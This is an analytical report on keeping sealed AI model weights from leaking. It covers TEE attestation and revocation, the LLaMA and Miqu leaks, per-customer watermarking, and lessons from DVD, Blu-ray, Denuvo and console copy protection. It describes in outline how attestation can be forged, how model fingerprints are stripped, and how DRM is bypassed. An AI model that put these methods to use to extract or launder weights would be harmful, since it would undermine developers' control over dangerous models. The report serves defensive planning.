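AMD's SEV-SNP uses a different signing key for each firmware version, derived from a root secret in the chip. When the machine starts, permanent code in the chip hashes the root secret, more times for older firmware, and gives the firmware only the result. A hash is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse.

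For a small example, suppose there are four firmware versions, the root secret is 37, and the "hash" squares a number and keeps the last two digits:

| Firmware version | Calculation | Secret given to the firmware |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (newest) | None | 37 |
| 2 | 37² = 1369 | 69 |
| 1 | 69² = 4761 | 61 |
| 0 (oldest) | 61² = 3721 | 21 |

An attacker who breaks version 1 learns 61. Squaring it gives 21, so the attacker can also sign for version 0. To sign for version 2, the attacker would need its secret, a two-digit number whose square ends in 61. Only four numbers qualify (19, 31, 69 and 81), so in this toy example the attacker could try them all. The root secret in a real chip has 256 bits, and AMD's hash leaves no practical way to work backwards.

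The real design applies a chain like this to each of three updatable layers, and each layer's version number can run from 0 to 255. It also adds a step between layers so that one layer's secret can't substitute for another's. As with a single chain, a customer who breaks old firmware can forge attestations for that version and older ones, but an up-to-date verifier rejects them.

### Why patches can't repair EPYC Milan

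The scheme fails if anyone learns the root secret. In the example, a person who knows 37 can calculate the secrets for all four versions. The software-only attack that Shen and Qin published in May 2026 recovers the real root secret of EPYC Milan chips.

An attacker who has a chip's root secret can defeat TCB recovery on that chip. If AMD releases firmware with a higher version number, the attacker can calculate the key for that version too. Requesting the newest reference data or shortening the grace period wouldn't help, because the forged attestation would always list a version that passes.

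AMD did not think the result called for action. In its April 29 reply, which Shen and Qin reproduce, AMD explained that the attack first required another one, which the researchers call MilanLaunchy, and that MilanLaunchy relied on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on May 12, calls MilanLaunchy "a legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that doesn't work on newer firmware.

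The new firmware protects a machine only while its owner keeps it installed. An owner who wants to extract the weights can reinstall the old version, because the permanent boot code in Milan chips does not prevent this rollback. AMD's 2021 fix relied on attestation to reveal the old firmware, but attestation no longer does so once the owner has the root secret. AMD's answer would be reasonable if the owner and the attacker were always different people, but with a sealed model on a customer's premises they may be the same.

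Shen and Qin suggest stronger boot code and better write protection for the fuses that hold the secret. Nobody can change the boot code in a finished chip, so these changes would mainly help future processors. The published experiments used Milan processors, so they don't show that AMD's later generations have the same flaw.

### NVIDIA's certificates and the "hold" status

A sealed model also depends on GPUs, and NVIDIA can withdraw trust from either the chip or its software. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists three sets of certificates that a verifier checks. One is for the GPU's attestation, and the other two are for the reference values for its driver and its VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. NVIDIA can make a driver fail verification on every customer's machine by revoking that driver's certificate, without revoking any GPUs.

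The verifier checks the current status of each certificate with an NVIDIA service, which returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". A random number in the request prevents a customer from replaying an old "good" response. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes the random number as optional, so developers should make sure their verifiers include it.

If NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate, its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and replace it. NVIDIA can also revoke a certificate with the reason "hold", which in ordinary certificate practice means a suspension that the issuer may later lift. The verifier then produces a warning. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* includes this status in its table of supported driver and firmware combinations, so operators can check it before installing one.

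The developer has to decide in advance how its key-release policy treats a certificate that is on hold. Treating a hold as a full revocation could stop a hospital's model over a problem that NVIDIA resolves within days. Ignoring the hold would leave the key available while NVIDIA has doubts about the software. A workable compromise might be to let existing customers restart their models for a short time but refuse keys to any new machine.

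### Old data at air-gapped sites

An air-gapped verifier can't check a certificate's current status with NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores reference values and certificate status responses on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it.

Suppose a site refreshes its cache on the first of each month, and NVIDIA revokes a driver's certificate on the third. The local verifier will find the old "good" answer and accept the driver for another four weeks. The random number can't prevent this, because a cached answer can't contain a number that the verifier generates later.

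A hostile customer could skip refreshing the verification data. Expiry dates limit how long this works, but Intel's verification software lets a verifier accept expired data. That option is useful during an outage, but it would remove the limit. If the customer administers the verifier, the developer relies on the customer to leave the option off.

The developer could solve part of the problem by combining the refresh with the license renewal. When an employee carries a renewal code to an air-gapped site, the same memory stick can hold the latest reference data, and the sealed software can reject the code unless the data is recent enough. The customer would then have to accept any new revocations to keep the model running. Revocations would arrive only with each renewal, so a site that renews quarterly might trust a broken driver for three months.

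Patching an air-gapped machine can also require a trip. After a recovery that affects firmware other than the TDX module, Intel requires the operator to register the machine again. In Intel's offline procedure, the operator saves the machine's details to a file and sends them from another computer connected to the internet.

### The chip maker also has a switch

Developers of sealed models share the power to revoke with the companies that make the chips. Intel and NVIDIA can revoke a certificate, reject a firmware version or end support for a chip generation. Verifiers get the certificates for AMD's versioned keys from AMD's own service, so AMD could also decline to supply one. Any of these steps can prevent a customer from restarting a sealed model, whatever the developer wants.

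This switch is narrower than the kill switch that NVIDIA has rejected. A GPU with a revoked certificate can still run any program that doesn't require attestation, which is proof of a working TEE. However, the difference may matter little to a hospital that bought the server to run one sealed model.

The developer can be stricter than the chip maker, for example by rejecting all Milan machines while AMD continues to vouch for them. It can also be more lenient, as CyberLink was, and accept the risk. But the developer can't make the chip maker investigate or issue a patch sooner. Secret's developers had to stop all machine registrations because Intel's recovery was still months away.

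The chip maker's reference data can also be wrong. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Scott_R_Intel acknowledged that, from mid-May 2025, Intel's data had been "over-enforcing" a requirement, so some machines needed a BIOS update to get the best attestation result when a microcode update should have been enough. Intel scheduled a correction for several processor families for August 8, almost three months later. The error affected only verifiers that had requested the early data or recovery 19 by number, so the developers most careful about security were the most likely to turn away customers who had patched correctly. A developer with a strict policy therefore needs someone who can review refusals and grant temporary, recorded exceptions, so that a hospital doesn't lose its model over an error in Intel's data.

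## Why does one leaked copy matter so much?

All of a developer's customers normally receive the same weights, so a leak from one customer can undo revocation for all the others. Anyone who gets the weights in readable form can copy them to any machine with enough memory, and no lease or key-release service affects that copy. This property is usually called "break once, run anywhere".

Giving each customer a separate encryption key doesn't limit the damage from a leak, because every key unlocks the same weights. The developer can revoke one customer's key without cutting off the others, but this works only while the weights stay encrypted. If an unencrypted copy leaks, the developer can train a new model, but the leaked one will still work.

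*Self-Protecting Digital Content* (2015), a study of piracy on video discs, found that most commercial security systems "fail catastrophically" once someone compromises one implementation. It said such designs can work in limited deployments, but predicted that any major standard would attract very determined attackers. A sealed model with forty customers is a limited deployment, but it may attract the same kind of attacker because a single file can be worth so much.

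### How the risk grows with the number of customers

Suppose each of *n* customers independently leaks the weights with probability *p*. One customer keeps them safe with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 2% and *n* = 50, this is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

| Customers | Chance of a leak if *p* = 2% | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.5% |
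|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% |
| 200 | 98% | 63% |

Cutting each customer's leak risk to a quarter lets the developer serve about four times as many customers at the same overall risk. To keep the overall risk at 10% with fifty customers, the developer would need to reduce *p*, the risk per customer, to about 0.2%. If each customer's risk is 2% per year, the chance of at least one leak among fifty customers over three years is about 95%.

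These values of *p* are only examples, because there have been too few public leaks to estimate a real one. The formula also gives every customer the same risk, although a single careless or hostile customer may account for most of the danger.

### When one flaw exposes every customer

The formula assumes that leaks at different customers are independent. That is reasonable for a bribed administrator or a lost backup, but not for a flaw in a processor that all the customers use.

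Suppose fifty well-chosen customers each have a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 5%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that someone publishes a hardware flaw that year, and that each customer would then have a 20% chance of leaking. At least one leak would be almost certain after such a flaw, so the possibility of one roughly doubles the total risk, to just under 10%.

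Choosing customers more carefully can reduce the ordinary risk of a leak, but the flaw still adds about five percentage points unless vetting also changes what customers do after it appears. Selling to ten customers instead of fifty hardly helps, because there would still be an 89% chance that at least one of them leaks the weights after a flaw. Splitting customers between Intel and AMD machines could make things worse, since a flaw in either would be enough to allow a leak. The developer can do more by reacting quickly, for example by refusing keys to affected machines before their owners learn to exploit the flaw.

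### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on February 24, 2023. It sent the weights to researchers it approved case by case, under a noncommercial license. A week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The VICE article *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

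The link used BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon available through a variety of torrents. LLaMA's four sizes had 118 billion weights in total, or about 236 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. At 40 megabytes per second, downloading all four would take less than two hours.

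Meta (2023) sent the code-hosting site GitHub a takedown notice on March 20. The notice named one repository, but users had already made so many copies of it that GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. The takedown had no effect on the torrents. In a letter to Meta that June, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) described LLaMA as available to "anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight".

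The second leak came from a customer. Around January 28, 2024, a user called miqudev posted *miqu-1-70b* on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, attributed the leak to "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mensch called it an old model and, instead of demanding its removal, left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". The files were still on Hugging Face in April 2025.

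Nobody had to break any protection in these cases, because Meta and Mistral had given out readable weights. Sealing the model would probably have stopped an over-enthusiastic employee from leaking it.

As of early December 2026, no leak of a developer's restricted weights since LLaMA and Miqu appears to be publicly known, though some may have stayed secret. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) still gives only those two as examples.

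People would also be ready to preserve a newly leaked model. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only BitTorrent site that rewards people for storing openly released models, with four times the usual credit for a model with only one remaining copy. On November 30 its catalogue had 33 entries totalling about 936 gigabytes, and 23 of these were models altered to stop them refusing requests. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises links that "can never be taken down". Both sites are for open models, but the same method would work for leaked ones.

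### What limits the damage

The size of a model does little to prevent leaks. Sending a terabyte of weights over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, which gives an alert security team time to notice, but an insider can carry the weights out on a portable drive instead. Leakers can also shrink a model through quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. The smallest Miqu file was 25.5 gigabytes, or about three bits per weight.

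The hardware needed to run a model is a better barrier against hobbyists. At one byte per weight, just holding a trillion-weight model in memory would take thirteen 80-gigabyte GPUs. Smaller models are much easier to run. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that users soon ran the 65-billion-weight version on a single data-centre GPU and the 13-billion-weight version on a MacBook Pro. Liu and colleagues note that a more recent model with 117 billion weights runs on one 80-gigabyte GPU. Hardware costs won't stop a company, a government or the revoked customer, who already bought a server to run the model.

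A leaked model comes without updates or technical support. This matters less to a skilled user with one task in mind than to a bank that needs somebody to call when the system fails. Volunteers may supply the missing tools, as when one user produced a version of Miqu in a more convenient format within days of its leak. The lack of updates can also make a leak more dangerous, because the developer can't correct a safety problem in copies it doesn't control.

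Legal risk mainly deters established businesses, which have auditors and insurers to satisfy and assets to lose. Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF*, a page for a model built partly from Miqu, warns that the model is "based on a leaked asset" and has no license. In August 2026 the page was still online but showed only five downloads in the previous month, probably in large part because the model is old. A criminal group, or a company in a country whose courts won't help the developer, has less reason to worry about the license.

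Almost any leak does less commercial damage as the model becomes obsolete. A customer that keeps a revoked model for two years may find that its competitors have something much better, perhaps for free. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, says researchers see China's open-weight models closing the capability gap with the United States. Obsolescence helps a developer worried about unpaid fees, but a model that was revoked because it could help someone make a weapon is just as able to do so after better models arrive.

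### Marking each customer's copy

A developer can alter each customer's weights slightly so that it can trace a leaked copy to the customer it came from. The altered copies still do the same work, so an attacker who breaks the protection on just one can let others run the model on any suitable hardware.

Liu and colleagues designed such a scheme for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. When a marked model receives one of the developer's secret trigger phrases, its router picks an expert that stands for one symbol of the customer's code. Each code has 16 positions with four possible symbols at each, which allows 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, codes. The developer trains 64 small changes to the weights once, then adds a different combination of 16 to each customer's copy without further training.

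The researchers made 50 marked copies of each of five models and read every code correctly. They also identified every copy in trials with up to 10,000 customers. If a thief offers the model only as an online service, the developer can send it the trigger phrases and study the answers. This method recovered 234 of 240 codes in full from text answers alone.

On four standard tests, marked models kept an average of 96.9% of their original accuracy, but one model's reading-comprehension score fell from 45.7 to 38.3. Customers who pay for the full model may object to a loss like that.

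### Can a leaker remove the mark?

Many marks are easy to defeat. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten marking schemes against attacks by someone who runs a stolen model as an online service. All of the developer's identifying queries failed for eight of the schemes, and 94% and 65% failed for the other two. The models remained useful to ordinary users. *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removed marks of one common type by retraining models on fewer than 1,000 examples.

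Marks are harder to remove if the leaker doesn't know what to look for. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports tests in which retraining could erase the marks an attacker had seen but didn't reliably erase the others. A developer can therefore put several marks in each copy and keep some in reserve.

Liu and colleagues' marks did better, but only against attacks the researchers ran themselves. After they removed the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers, only 69% to 77% of the symbols were readable from the router signal, though they could still recover every code by comparing the altered weights with the originals. That comparison requires the leaked file, so a leaker who publishes the weights is easier to trace than one who offers the model only through a service. The record of earlier schemes is a good reason to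 wait for outside attacks before relying on this one.

Two customers can also average the weights of their copies, which makes each mark fainter. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* that averaging could erase existing marks in image generators without extra computation.

One defence is to give customers overlapping sets of marks. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) puts each mark into each copy with a probability of 24.3%. If there are 2,048 marks and three customers collude, about 29 marks will be in all three copies, so comparing the copies won't reveal them. An innocent customer's copy would contain only about seven of those 29. The paper reports near-perfect detection of three-way collusion with more than 2,048 marks. Liu and colleagues' standard code could identify at least one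 colluder in groups of up to 30 when there were 100 customers, but only in groups of up to five when there were 10,000.

Fei and colleagues arrange the weights so that averaging two customers' copies ruins the model. Averaging two copies of one image generator raised its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, from 23 to 79. This discourages collusion, but a customer can still leak a working model by sharing a single unaltered copy.

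### Why tracing doesn't revoke the copy

Tracing works mainly by making people afraid of being caught. *BlackCATT* (2026), a tracing scheme for models that several organisations train together, points out that colluders can't reliably estimate their chance of detection. That uncertainty should worry a hospital with a reputation and a contract to protect, and it gives a careless customer a reason to secure its backups. It deters a rogue insider less, because the mark identifies the hospital rather than the employee. The leaked copy may also have been stolen from the hospital in a break-in.

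A customer that the developer has already cut off has less to lose. If it runs the extracted model only inside its own building, the developer may never get a copy to examine or a service to query, which would make the mark useless.

If the developer traces a leak to a customer, it can sue the customer and refuse it future models, but the leaked copy keeps running. Mistral had marked the Miqu weights and knew that they had come from a customer's employee, but anyone could still download them more than a year later.

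## How well has software copy protection held up against determined crackers?

Film studios, game publishers and television companies have locked digital products on customers' machines since the 1990s. Their record is the best available evidence of how long a lock on AI weights might last. Crackers broke most of these locks within a year, and some within hours, but a few held for a decade.

### DVDs: a lock nobody could repair

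The Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypted films on DVDs from about 1996. Each licensed player contained a secret key, and each disc carried its own key encrypted for those players. In October 1999, three programmers released DeCSS, a free program that decrypted the discs.

In principle, the industry could have made new DVDs that didn't work with a leaked player key. But CSS keys were only 40 bits long (about 1.1 trillion possibilities), and flaws in the cipher soon let home computers find other players' keys. Revoking only the leaked key would therefore have achieved nothing, and revoking every key would have left all existing players unable to play new DVDs. Programmers still maintain a free library for decrypting DVDs and released a new version in July 2026.

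### How a new Blu-ray disc shuts out a revoked player

The designers of the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects Blu-ray and its defunct rival HD DVD, expected leaks and planned for recovery. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS)* (2012), the specification from the body that licenses the system, describes how a player opens a disc:

1. The manufacturer builds a set of secret device keys into the player.
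2. The disc carries a media key block, which contains one key, the media key, in encrypted form.
3. The player uses its device keys to decrypt the media key. That key unlocks another, which decrypts the film.
4. If a player's device keys leak, AACS LA issues a new media key block for future discs. The leaked keys can't recover the media key from the new block.

The new block has to exclude one player without any contact with the others. Suppose there are four players, A to D, and for each player there is a key that the other three can calculate but that player can't. To revoke C, AACS LA encrypts the media key with the key that C can't calculate. A, B and D can still play the disc.

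The real system supports about two billion players. It arranges the keys in a tree so that each player can store a small set of them and calculate the rest. Revoking a player takes an average of 1.28 encrypted copies of the media key, at 16 bytes each, so revoking a thousand scattered players adds only about 20 kilobytes of key data to a disc.

This method also works on players that never go online. According to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *AACS Cracked?*, the revocation arrives on new discs, so an owner who wants to watch new films can't avoid it by keeping a cracked player away from updates.

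Nobody can change the media key block on a disc after it leaves the factory, so a leaked key will always decrypt it.

### The 2007 leaks

In late 2006 and early 2007, hobbyists found AACS keys in the memory of PCs running licensed player software. By February 13, they had published a key that could decrypt every disc released until then. AACS LA demanded that websites remove the key, which was only 16 bytes long, but users kept reposting it, and some sites stopped trying to delete it.

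In April, AACS LA revoked the keys of two popular programs, PowerDVD and WinDVD, and told their users to get new keys through what it called "a straightforward online update". The first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due in shops on May 22. *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, attributes part of the three-month delay to the license agreement, which entitled manufacturers to ninety days' notice before AACS LA revoked their keys.

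The revocation stopped the leaked keys from opening the new discs. But on May 17, five days before the discs' release date, an Antiguan company called SlySoft updated its copying software to open them. SlySoft had apparently taken a key from another player and kept it secret until AACS LA had revoked all the keys it knew about.

Later rounds went much the same way:

| Version of the media key block | First discs | First known break | Time to break |
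|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 18, 2006 | February 13, 2007 | 301 days |
| 3 | May 22, 2007 | May 17, 2007 | Broken 5 days before release |
| 7 | April 6, 2008 | April 11, 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | August 26, 2008 | August 26, 2008 | Same day |
| 9 | About September 3, 2008 | March 20, 2009 | About 198 days |
| 12 | October 9, 2008 | April 6, 2009 | 179 days |

The dates for versions 9 and 12 are when hobbyists published results, so commercial copying tools may have worked sooner. AACS LA kept issuing new versions and had reached version 78 by August 2022.

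### When revoking a key makes things worse

AACS LA had to identify the player a copying tool relied on before it could revoke that player. A reader of Princeton CITP's post suggested making a test disc that excluded half the players. If the tool still worked on the disc, its key came from the half that was not excluded. Repeating this would identify one player among a thousand in about ten tests.

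Even then, revocation could backfire. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), part of the same series, describes an attacker who secretly holds a player's keys and uses them to release a few films a week. If AACS LA revokes those keys, the attacker no longer has a reason to keep them secret and may publish them, which would let anyone decrypt every disc made before the revocation. AACS LA may therefore do better by leaving the keys valid and tolerating the few releases a week.

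An AI developer could face a similar choice if it learns that a customer is secretly running an extracted copy of its model. Cutting off updates and support might remove the customer's last reason not to publish the weights.

A later post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series estimates how much of the value of copy protection the studios could keep. Let *C* be the average time an attacker needs to break a new player, and let *L* measure how long a disc stays valuable, with its value declining exponentially. If both sides play their best strategies, the studios keep roughly

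*C* / (*C* + *L*).

Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* guessed that attackers would need about three weeks to extract keys from updated software. If a disc's commercial life is twelve weeks, the studios keep 3/15, or 20%. One reader objected that discs earn most of their money faster, since no title in the top ten had been there for more than five weeks. With a commercial life of three weeks, the studios would keep half. Copy protection that is broken quickly can therefore still be worth having if the product also loses its value quickly.

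For 4K Blu-ray discs, AACS LA kept the new specification secret and relied on Intel's SGX on PCs. According to a conference programme from CCC, the German hackers' association, this design resisted outside analysis for years, until the researchers who attacked PowerDVD published its workings. However, copies of 4K discs were already circulating by 2017, while the design was still secret.

### Denuvo: buying time for new games

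The Austrian company Denuvo sells copy protection for PC games. A protected game must activate online to receive a token tied to the player's computer. Denuvo also spreads its checks through the game's own code, which makes them much harder to remove than a single license check.

The time crackers need has gone up and down since the first protected game, *FIFA 15*, came out in September 2014:

| Period | How long the protection lasted |
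|---|---|
| Late 2014 | About a month for the first cracks |
| January 2016 | A leading group nearly gave up on *Just Cause 3* |
| October 2017 | Hours for several major games |
| 2018 | About three months for *Assassin's Creed Origins*, but *Hitman 2* fell three days before its official release |
| 2019 | Less than a week for at least six games |
| 2026 | Hours for some new games, but almost a year for *Mafia: The Old Country* |

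These are prominent cases and don't give an average. Few people have ever had the skill to crack Denuvo, so the figures also reflect how many of them were active and which games interested them.

William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated in 2024 how much revenue publishers lose when someone cracks a game. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* reports a sample of 86 games protected by Denuvo and released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Volckmann compared games cracked at different times and treated the timing as largely random. Publishers rarely release weekly sales figures, so he used Steam reviews and player counts instead, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

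A crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its revenue, while a crack after six weeks cost about 5%. After twelve weeks the effect was close to zero. Press accounts differ on the average loss. Slashdot gives 19%, while Heise's *Games* gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks.

The pattern is plausible because most games earn much of their money soon after release. The exact percentages are less certain because crackers may target popular games first, which would make the timing non-random, and because reviews are only a rough guide to sales. The study also compares cracked Denuvo games with uncracked ones, so it doesn't show whether using Denuvo earns a publisher more than selling the game without protection. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks with "minimal losses", and might gain customers who dislike the software.

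### Denuvo in 2026

In early 2026, hackers found a way around recent versions of Denuvo without removing it. They ran a hypervisor beneath Windows that intercepted some of the game's requests to the processor and returned false answers, so Denuvo's checks passed. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* calls this a bypass rather than a crack, which changes the game's own code. Users had to switch off almost all of Windows' low-level security features to use the bypass.

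Many users accepted that risk. TechSpot reported that one group was releasing tens of bypassed games a day, and that major titles such as *Resident Evil Requiem* had been cracked within hours. Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, promised a countermeasure. TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks* mentions daily license checks as one possibility, but says they would annoy paying players and might not work.

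Traditional cracks also continued. In September, Denuvo sued an anonymous cracker called voices38 in a California federal court over 26 games. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reports that voices38 had released five Denuvo cracks in one day earlier that month. In October, Denuvo still didn't know who voices38 was. It asked the court for permission to demand identifying details from Discord, Reddit and Steam's owner, Valve, according to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker ‘voices38’, Reveals Crypto Transactions*.

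The hypervisor bypass of Denuvo is weak evidence against the security of sealed models. Denuvo relies on responses that a hypervisor can falsify, whereas a TEE is designed to protect its contents even if the hypervisor is malicious. Denuvo is more like a license check in a program that ships with unencrypted model weights.

### Windows and imitation license servers

Microsoft lets large organisations activate Windows through a server on their own network. Each activation lasts 180 days, and the computer tries to renew it every seven days. In the notation used for leases, *L* is 180 and *r* is 7, so an honest company can go at least 173 days without its server before any activation expires.

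Microsoft's Key Management Service (KMS) activates volume-licensed copies of Windows for 180 days at a time, and each computer renews its activation by contacting a KMS server. Crackers have written programs that imitate this server and approve any computer that asks. If a computer keeps renewing through one of these programs, its activation never expires, so Microsoft can't use the 180-day limit to control it. Similar programs imitate the floating-license servers used by expensive engineering software.

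This trick wouldn't work on a sealed model by itself, because the imitation server wouldn't have the decryption key.

The most widely quoted figures on unlicensed software come from BSA, a trade association for software companies. Its 2018 survey estimated that 37% of the software on the world's personal computers in 2017 was unlicensed, with a commercial value of $46.3 billion. BSA's contractor surveyed users and IT managers to estimate how much software was in use, then subtracted an estimate of how much people had paid for. An error in either estimate changes the result. BSA also has an interest in a high figure because it lobbies for stronger enforcement. The dollar value doesn't measure lost sales, since many of these users would have chosen a free program rather than pay.

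BSA estimated that 15% of software in the United States and 66% in China was unlicensed, although people in both countries used many of the same programs with the same copy protection. Incomes, prices and the risk of a lawsuit probably explain more of that gap than the technology does.

### The Xbox One held for twelve years

Microsoft released the Xbox One games console in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its hardware protection until March 2026. Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026) points to a 2019 talk in which Tony Chen, a security engineer at Microsoft, explained the design. Chen's team assumed the console's owner would attack the hardware, so they put the most important keys and checks inside a custom chip and treated everything outside it, including the memory and hard disk, as untrusted.

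A developer of sealed models needs this assumption, but the makers of server TEEs reject it. The Xbox One shows that a company can defend mass-produced hardware against its owners for many years if it designs the chip for that purpose.

Microsoft could also ban a modified console from its online service, which would take away much of what people bought it for. It gave hobbyists a cheap official mode for running their own programs, so they had less reason to attack the machine. Sony, by contrast, removed the option to install Linux on the PlayStation 3 after hackers ran some of their attacks from it. This angered hobbyists, and a group looking for a way to restore Linux found a serious flaw in how Sony generated its signatures. The Xbox One was also less popular than the PlayStation 4, which may have reduced the effort people put into breaking it.

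Markus Gaasedelen finally broke the original Xbox One with two brief, precisely timed drops in the chip's voltage. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) relays that the first drop made the chip skip the setup of its memory protection and the second let it run the attacker's code. Gaasedelen had to build new tools to observe the chip, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the number of restarts needed to find the right timing at between about 100,000 and millions. Microsoft can't patch the flaw because it is in permanent code inside the chip.

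TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls the attack impractical for widespread use. That is reassuring for a console maker, because everyone who wants to play copied games on an Xbox One must break their own console. It would not reassure an AI developer much, because a customer that extracted the weights once, even after a million restarts, could then run them on any suitable machine.

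### Pay television kept changing the keys

Satellite broadcasters send the same encrypted signal to everyone and give each subscriber a smart card that helps decrypt it. In early systems, the secrets were built into the receiver, so a broadcaster whose system was cracked had to replace the whole receiver. With smart cards, it could mail each subscriber a new card instead.

Through the 1990s, pirates reprogrammed the cards of DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster. On January 21, 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV broadcast a signal that permanently disabled a large number of pirated cards. Pirates could not avoid the signal by staying offline, because it arrived in the same broadcast as the programmes they wanted to watch. DirecTV then replaced its cards with newer designs, which held up much better.

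Custom chips that were difficult to copy helped protect the later cards. The broadcaster could also change the programme keys every few seconds, so a captured key became useless almost immediately unless someone could keep supplying new ones.

Pay-TV pirates can share a subscription without breaking the smart card. In card sharing, one person pays for a subscription and sends each new key over the internet to many unauthorised receivers. A customer with a sealed model could similarly pass on outsiders' questions and return the answers. As long as the weights remained inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), the developer could stop this by revoking that customer's access. However, it would first have to discover the arrangement without being able to see the prompts.

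### What carries over to AI models

Revoking a Blu-ray player or a pay-television smart card blocks access to new films or broadcasts. A model can answer new questions for years without receiving anything from the developer, so extracted weights are more like discs released before the revocation, which the player can still play.

A developer can still withhold future versions. If it expects to release a much better model every few months, a customer that wants the next one has a reason to cooperate. This threat is weakest when a customer plans to keep one model for a fixed task or has already decided to leave the developer.

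AI developers do have the advantage of fewer customers. AACS LA had to consider millions of households and give manufacturers ninety days' notice. A developer with forty customers knows who they are, can set much shorter notice periods in its contracts, and can refuse a key the same day it learns of a flaw. It can also afford to inspect or replace machines, which no film studio could do for a player costing a few hundred dollars.

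On the other hand, each copy of a model is worth far more. A pirate who cracks a film or a game gets something that sells for less than $100. A company that extracts the weights of a leading model may avoid years of fees or a very expensive training run, so it could afford specialists and equipment that few hobbyists have. One failure among the forty is also still enough to leak the model.

The Princeton formula doesn't fit a single model exactly, because it assumes a steady stream of new discs. But its assumption of exponential decline gives a simple estimate. If a lock breaks after time *T*, the developer has kept a fraction

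1 − *e*^(−*T*/*L*)

of the value of protecting that model. Suppose *L* is twelve months. A lock that lasts six months preserves about 39% of the value, and one that lasts two years preserves about 86%. These numbers are only an illustration, and they apply to lost revenue, not to the danger from a model that could help someone build a weapon.

The published record probably also makes copy protection look stronger than it is, because some breaks stay secret. Crackers who release games and films want an audience, so the public usually learns of their breaks soon. SlySoft, however, had a commercial reason to hide its key and did so until the key was useful. A company that extracts a model for its own use never has to reveal that it has done so.

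## Can a neural network be made useless without a secret key?

Encryption protects a model's weights only until something decrypts them. A key-locked network has the lock built into the weights, so anyone can load the file, but the model performs badly without a secret key. Researchers have built many such networks, and most do perform badly for a user who simply loads the file. They are much less effective against someone who tries to repair the model, and a customer that has had the key can usually keep it.

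### A lock made by shuffling three numbers

Suppose the last step of a small network multiplies three values by three weights and adds the results. The trained weights are 3, 1 and −2. For an input that produces the values 1, 4 and 2, the correct output is 3 + 4 − 4 = 3. To lock the network, the developer stores the weights in the order −2, 3, 1. The same input now gives −2 + 12 + 2 = 12.

The key is the original order. A user who has it can put the weights back in that order, or leave them shuffled and reorder the incoming values to match. In the second case, the values become 2, 1 and 4, and the output is −4 + 3 + 4 = 3 again. Another lock flips the signs of some weights, and its key lists which ones to flip back.

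There are about 10^2567 ways to order 1,000 weights, so nobody could find the right one by guessing. But the locked file still contains every original weight, so an attacker who knows roughly what the network should do may be able to work out where the weights belong, or retrain the network until its answers improve. A properly encrypted file gives an attacker no usable weights to start from.

### Keys built into chips

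Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, trained networks that depend on a secret key stored inside authorised chips. The developer can then publish the weights. Without the key, accuracy fell by between 73% and 80%, depending on the network and the task.

In this scheme, each internal unit computes its output from both its ordinary input and the chip's key, according to *RBNN* (2021), a later design for small devices. *RBNN* says that many cheaper devices have nowhere safe to store such a key, so it derives one from tiny differences between memory chips. In *Older and Wiser* (2024), Lin, Wang and colleagues deliberately aged the circuits of authorised chips and trained networks to suit them. Accuracy was nearly normal on those chips but only 10% on others.

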